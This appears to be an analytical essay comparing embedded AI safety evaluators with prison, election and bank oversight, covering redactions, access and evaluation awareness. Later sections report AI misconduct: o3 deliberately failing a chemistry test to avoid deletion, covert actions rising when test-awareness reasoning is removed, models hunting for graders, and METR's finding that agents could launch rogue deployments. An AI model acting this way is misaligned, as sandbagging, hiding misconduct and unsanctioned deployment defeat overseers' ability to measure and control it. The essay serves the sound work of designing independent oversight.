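A redaction does less harm if the observer is allowed to say that it happened. In the second row of the table, where p is 0.3, observers write up the problem at 96 companies, and the public learns about 29. Suppose the other 67 companies redact the finding, and one in five of all the remaining companies redacts something important for an innocent reason, such as a trade secret.

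Of the 971 reports without a visible problem, 18 percent have a hidden one. If observers can mention redactions, readers can tell which reports are more likely to be among them, because about 35 percent of reports with a redaction notice have a hidden problem, compared with 11.5 percent of those without a notice. Readers still don't know what the company cut, but they know which reports to doubt more, and a company with nothing to hide has a reason to redact less.

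Readers learn much less from the notice if companies redact something important from every report. All 971 reports would then carry a notice, and readers would be back at 18 percent. In the acceleration study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers learned that important material was missing but had little way to tell whether the cuts were innocent or damaging.

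Evaluators can help by describing redactions in more detail. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

A rule that covers only redactions would miss evidence that a company leaves out of its report from the start. The February report on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did not review whether it was appropriate to exclude this material.

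### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Basis of access | Who chooses and pays the observers | Private interviews | Publication | Cost of refusing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross detention visits | Geneva Conventions in wars between states, otherwise mostly consent | The ICRC chooses; mainly governments pay | Yes, with detainees the ICRC selects | Almost never | Usually none that the public sees |
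| CPT prison visits | Treaty | Member states elect the committee; the Council of Europe pays | Yes, by right | If the government agrees, as most do | A public statement |
| Election missions | Invitation | The mission chooses; donors pay | Yes, if the host follows the 2005 Declaration | The mission decides | Suspicion of cheating |
| US bank examiners | Federal law | The government chooses; banks pay fees | Examiners can question staff | Formal orders, but few other findings | Criminal penalties for obstruction |
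| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | Anthropic invited METR, which takes no fee | Interviews with staff | METR decides, but Anthropic can redact | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI's pilots | Agreement | OpenAI chose the groups; Transluce takes no fee | In Apollo's case, with staff OpenAI has approved | The groups write reports, but OpenAI can request redactions | Bad publicity |

AI evaluators do best on publication, where only election missions have a freer hand.

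The weakest point of independent AI evaluations is that a company can refuse access with few consequences. A treaty or law helps, although a government can withdraw from a treaty, as Russia did from the torture convention. Election missions gain access without a legal right because refusing them looks suspicious. If all the leading AI companies admitted evaluators for several years, refusing could look just as suspicious, but the few pilots so far have not yet created that expectation.

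METR and Transluce avoid the payment problem seen in Gujarat, but the companies still choose their evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots at least include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address the risk that an evaluator hopes for a job at OpenAI.

### AI development has no polling day

An election has a set date and published rules, so observers can prepare for it, and a quick count gives them an independent estimate of the result. An AI company trains, tests, changes and uses its models all year, so an observer who came only for launches would miss what happened in between. For example, Apollo Research says a misaligned model inside the company might start running copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

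METR looked into part of this danger in its pilot with four companies. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make these deployments hard to shut down, but it expected that to change substantially within months. A report on an AI company may describe models that its staff have already replaced, a problem that election observers do not face when they judge a single event such as Kenya's 2017 vote.

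The UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing whenever risk is likely to have risen, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general tests, when a company gives a released model a new tool such as web search, or when advances elsewhere let users get more out of an existing model. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue on legal grounds for ongoing evaluation of AI systems instead of one-off assessments. A bank's resident examiners are a better precedent for ongoing evaluation than election observers who leave after the count.

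A harder problem is that AI evaluations lack agreed rules, whereas election observers know what an honest count looks like. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. She wants outsiders to act more like scientists than auditors, investigating what the risks are and publishing as much evidence as they can.

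Apollo's plan to test four specific claims at OpenAI partly answers her, because "training did not incentivise subversion" is at least a claim that evidence could disprove. But evaluators who only tested a company's claims could miss a danger nobody had thought to make a claim about. Election observers had the same problem when they focused on ballot boxes while governments took over the courts and the press.

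### Employees instead of victims

A prison visitor can ask a detainee whether the guards beat him. The detainee knows the answer, has usually suffered the harm himself, and often wants outsiders to hear about it. The people a dangerous AI model might hurt are mostly members of the public who have never seen inside the company, so they have nothing to tell an evaluator. Evaluators therefore have to rely on employees, who know a lot but are paid by the company, may own its shares, and may believe in its work.

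Employees face much milder reprisals than prisoners do, and they can resign. But as the CPT's experience suggests, evaluators will hear few complaints if staff are afraid to talk, and a badly run company could then look better than a well-run one where people speak freely.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, recognises their right to report to government agencies and has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024. But hotline reports go to the company's own compliance, legal, security and employee relations teams. An employee who wants to tell Apollo's on-site assessors something still needs OpenAI's approval or involvement, so the company protects reports to government agencies better than conversations with those assessors.

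Evaluators have one advantage over prison visitors. A beating may leave no record, but training a model produces enormous amounts of data, including saved versions of the model and transcripts of its attempts at tasks. If the company keeps this data and lets evaluators search it, the evaluators can check an employee's account months later without a second witness.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

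Some evidence from AI evaluations would itself help an attacker, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. AI reports therefore need some redaction, for a reason that prison and election monitors rarely face. The CPT can usually describe a filthy cell or a beating without putting anyone in danger, as long as it protects the detainee who spoke.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators too need to keep their test questions secret, because a test loses its value if the developer has seen it. If the developer also hides its model, the public may be unable to check either the questions or the model.

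Evaluators who hold such material also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to examine models' internals, and that this requires safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data. A company can fairly ask about an evaluator's security before handing over its most sensitive files.

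Evaluators disagree about how much the public needs to see. Apollo Research argues that an independent group can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. Cotra objects that nobody could then tell whether the evaluators had done a good job. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge their work, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

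Readers who are given only a conclusion have to guess the values of a and r in the model. They might reasonably do that for the CPT, which has published hundreds of detailed reports. Embedded evaluators have been at work for only a few months, so until they have a longer record, Cotra's view is safer, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

### Where risky work could move

Political parties in Ghana moved cheating away from election observers. Nobody has documented an AI company moving risky work away from evaluators in the same way, so what follows is an inference from the election trials.

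The parties could see where the observers were, and an AI company would have the same advantage. It knows which teams and training runs the evaluators are examining because it agreed to the list. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concentrates on one large reinforcement learning run. If managers wanted to try a risky shortcut, they could use it in a different run, wait until the evaluators' contract ended, or give the work to a team the evaluators don't visit. They could also discuss it by phone instead of in writing.

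Managers might do some of this without meaning to deceive anyone. A team under time pressure could prefer to work where it doesn't have to explain itself to visitors.

In the Afghanistan trial, officials didn't know which polling centres researchers had left out, and fraud apparently didn't move to nearby ones. Evaluators could likewise keep staff from knowing which training run they will examine, by choosing it after it has finished and working from the saved records. They would need a complete list of runs, and records of total computing use would help them check it. A large run would be hard to hide in those totals, but a small experiment would be much easier to miss.

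### Watching the company and watching the model

Prison observers watch the people who run the prison, but embedded evaluators have to watch both the company's staff and the model, which may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) treats evaluation awareness as a new form of the old problem of people working towards a measure instead of the goal it is supposed to track.

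Evidence of evaluation awareness has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported signs of it in 1 to 2 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent for some experimental models. During a test, some models searched for the program that would grade them. Training may encourage this. According to Apollo Research, its joint work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

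By early 2026, models were also saying less often that they recognized an evaluation. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that British government testers found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Someone relying on the models' answers and reasoning would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

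Recognising a test would be harmless if the model behaved the same way regardless. An experiment on OpenAI's o3 model suggests otherwise. Apollo and OpenAI edited the model's chain of thought and counted its covert actions, meaning misconduct that it concealed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

| Change to the model's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
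|---|---|---|
| Removed passages about possibly being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted such passages | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The effect went in the expected direction both times, which is good evidence that the model's beliefs about its situation caused part of the difference. But this evidence comes from one older model, and the size of the effect could be quite different in others.

In another test, o3 read a note suggesting that models with high scores on a chemistry exam would be deleted. According to O'Brien, it worked out the right answers and then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail. An observer could have confirmed that staff used the right questions, counted every attempt and marked the answers correctly, but the score would still have understated how much chemistry the model knew.

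An election official may stop stuffing ballots because an observer is in the room. Embedded evaluators could have the same effect on employees, who may keep better records or resist changing a threshold after seeing the score. But a model usually receives only the text and tools of the test, so it can't react to the observer. It reacts to clues in the task, such as an artificial office or a grading file, and these are the same whether or not METR is watching. An observer can therefore lead employees to run a test more honestly without making its result more accurate.

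A model's behaviour in tests can seriously weaken an otherwise excellent arrangement. When a, r and p are all 0.9, a clean report lowers a 20 percent chance of a problem to about 6 percent. If the model's behaviour in tests halves the observers' chance of meeting the problem, a clean report lowers it only to about 14 percent. Better interviews, fees and publication rights can't make up for this loss.

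Evaluators therefore ask for what they call white-box access, which lets them examine and change what happens inside a model. Apollo's proposal covers several kinds:

- the raw chain of thought, in case the model mentions the test there
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further, which may bring out tendencies that safety training has hidden
- activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces an answer
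- controls that weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test

Anthropic has used the last two itself. In Claude Mythos Preview, it detected evaluation awareness in 0.8 percent of cases from the model's writing and in 6.5 percent from its activations. A separate method that translates internal activity into text showed signs of awareness 16 percent of the time, though the model never mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the signals related to this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

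Suppressing those signals is a bit like visiting a prison unannounced, because it removes some of the warning. But it is a cruder tool, since changing a model's internal signals might also affect its behaviour in ways unrelated to the test. The different detection rates also show that researchers don't yet agree on how to measure awareness.

Apollo has a financial interest in wider access because outside evaluation is its business, but its central request is modest. It asks that outside evaluators get methods equivalent to those a company's own staff used to reach their conclusion. Otherwise an outsider could repeat the test, get the same reassuring score, and miss what the staff could see inside the model.

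Evaluators can also examine records of a model's real work inside a company. These show how the model behaved outside tests, although it might have mistaken some of that work for a test. For a problem that appears only in use, evaluators could learn more from a few thousand of these records than from another carefully supervised test.

### Whether evaluators have changed a company's conduct

There is some direct evidence that outside reviewers have changed what AI companies write. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of an Anthropic risk report and obtained further non-public evidence about its arguments, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic clearly revised the report between those dates, but not necessarily because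 of METR's criticisms.

A better risk report is useful, and writing one may make staff notice a weak argument, but it doesn't show that a company trained a model differently, delayed a release or repaired a safeguard because evaluators were there. METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring during its three-week exercise, but that doesn't show that Anthropic fixed them. OpenAI's published list of recommendations it adopted before releasing gpt-oss comes closer to showing changed conduct, although those reviewers weren't embedded and the account is OpenAI's own.

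Companies have also changed their conduct for reasons other than outside evaluation. Cotra wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. At that point, METR's team had not yet received employee-like access at Anthropic, and OpenAI had not yet announced its pilots. The same incidents helped persuade the companies to invite evaluators, so anyone comparing safety before and after the evaluators arrived could easily credit them with improvements that the incidents caused. Studies of prison visits have the same problem.

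A randomized trial would be possible inside a large company. Evaluators could tell a random half of its teams that their next safety tests would be checked, much as researchers sent letters to polling managers in Afghanistan. The evaluators could then check both halves' records for skipped tests, uncounted attempts and changed thresholds. But the Afghan trial had 471 polling centres, while a company may have only a few dozen suitable teams, and their members talk to each other, so the other half could hear about the checks.
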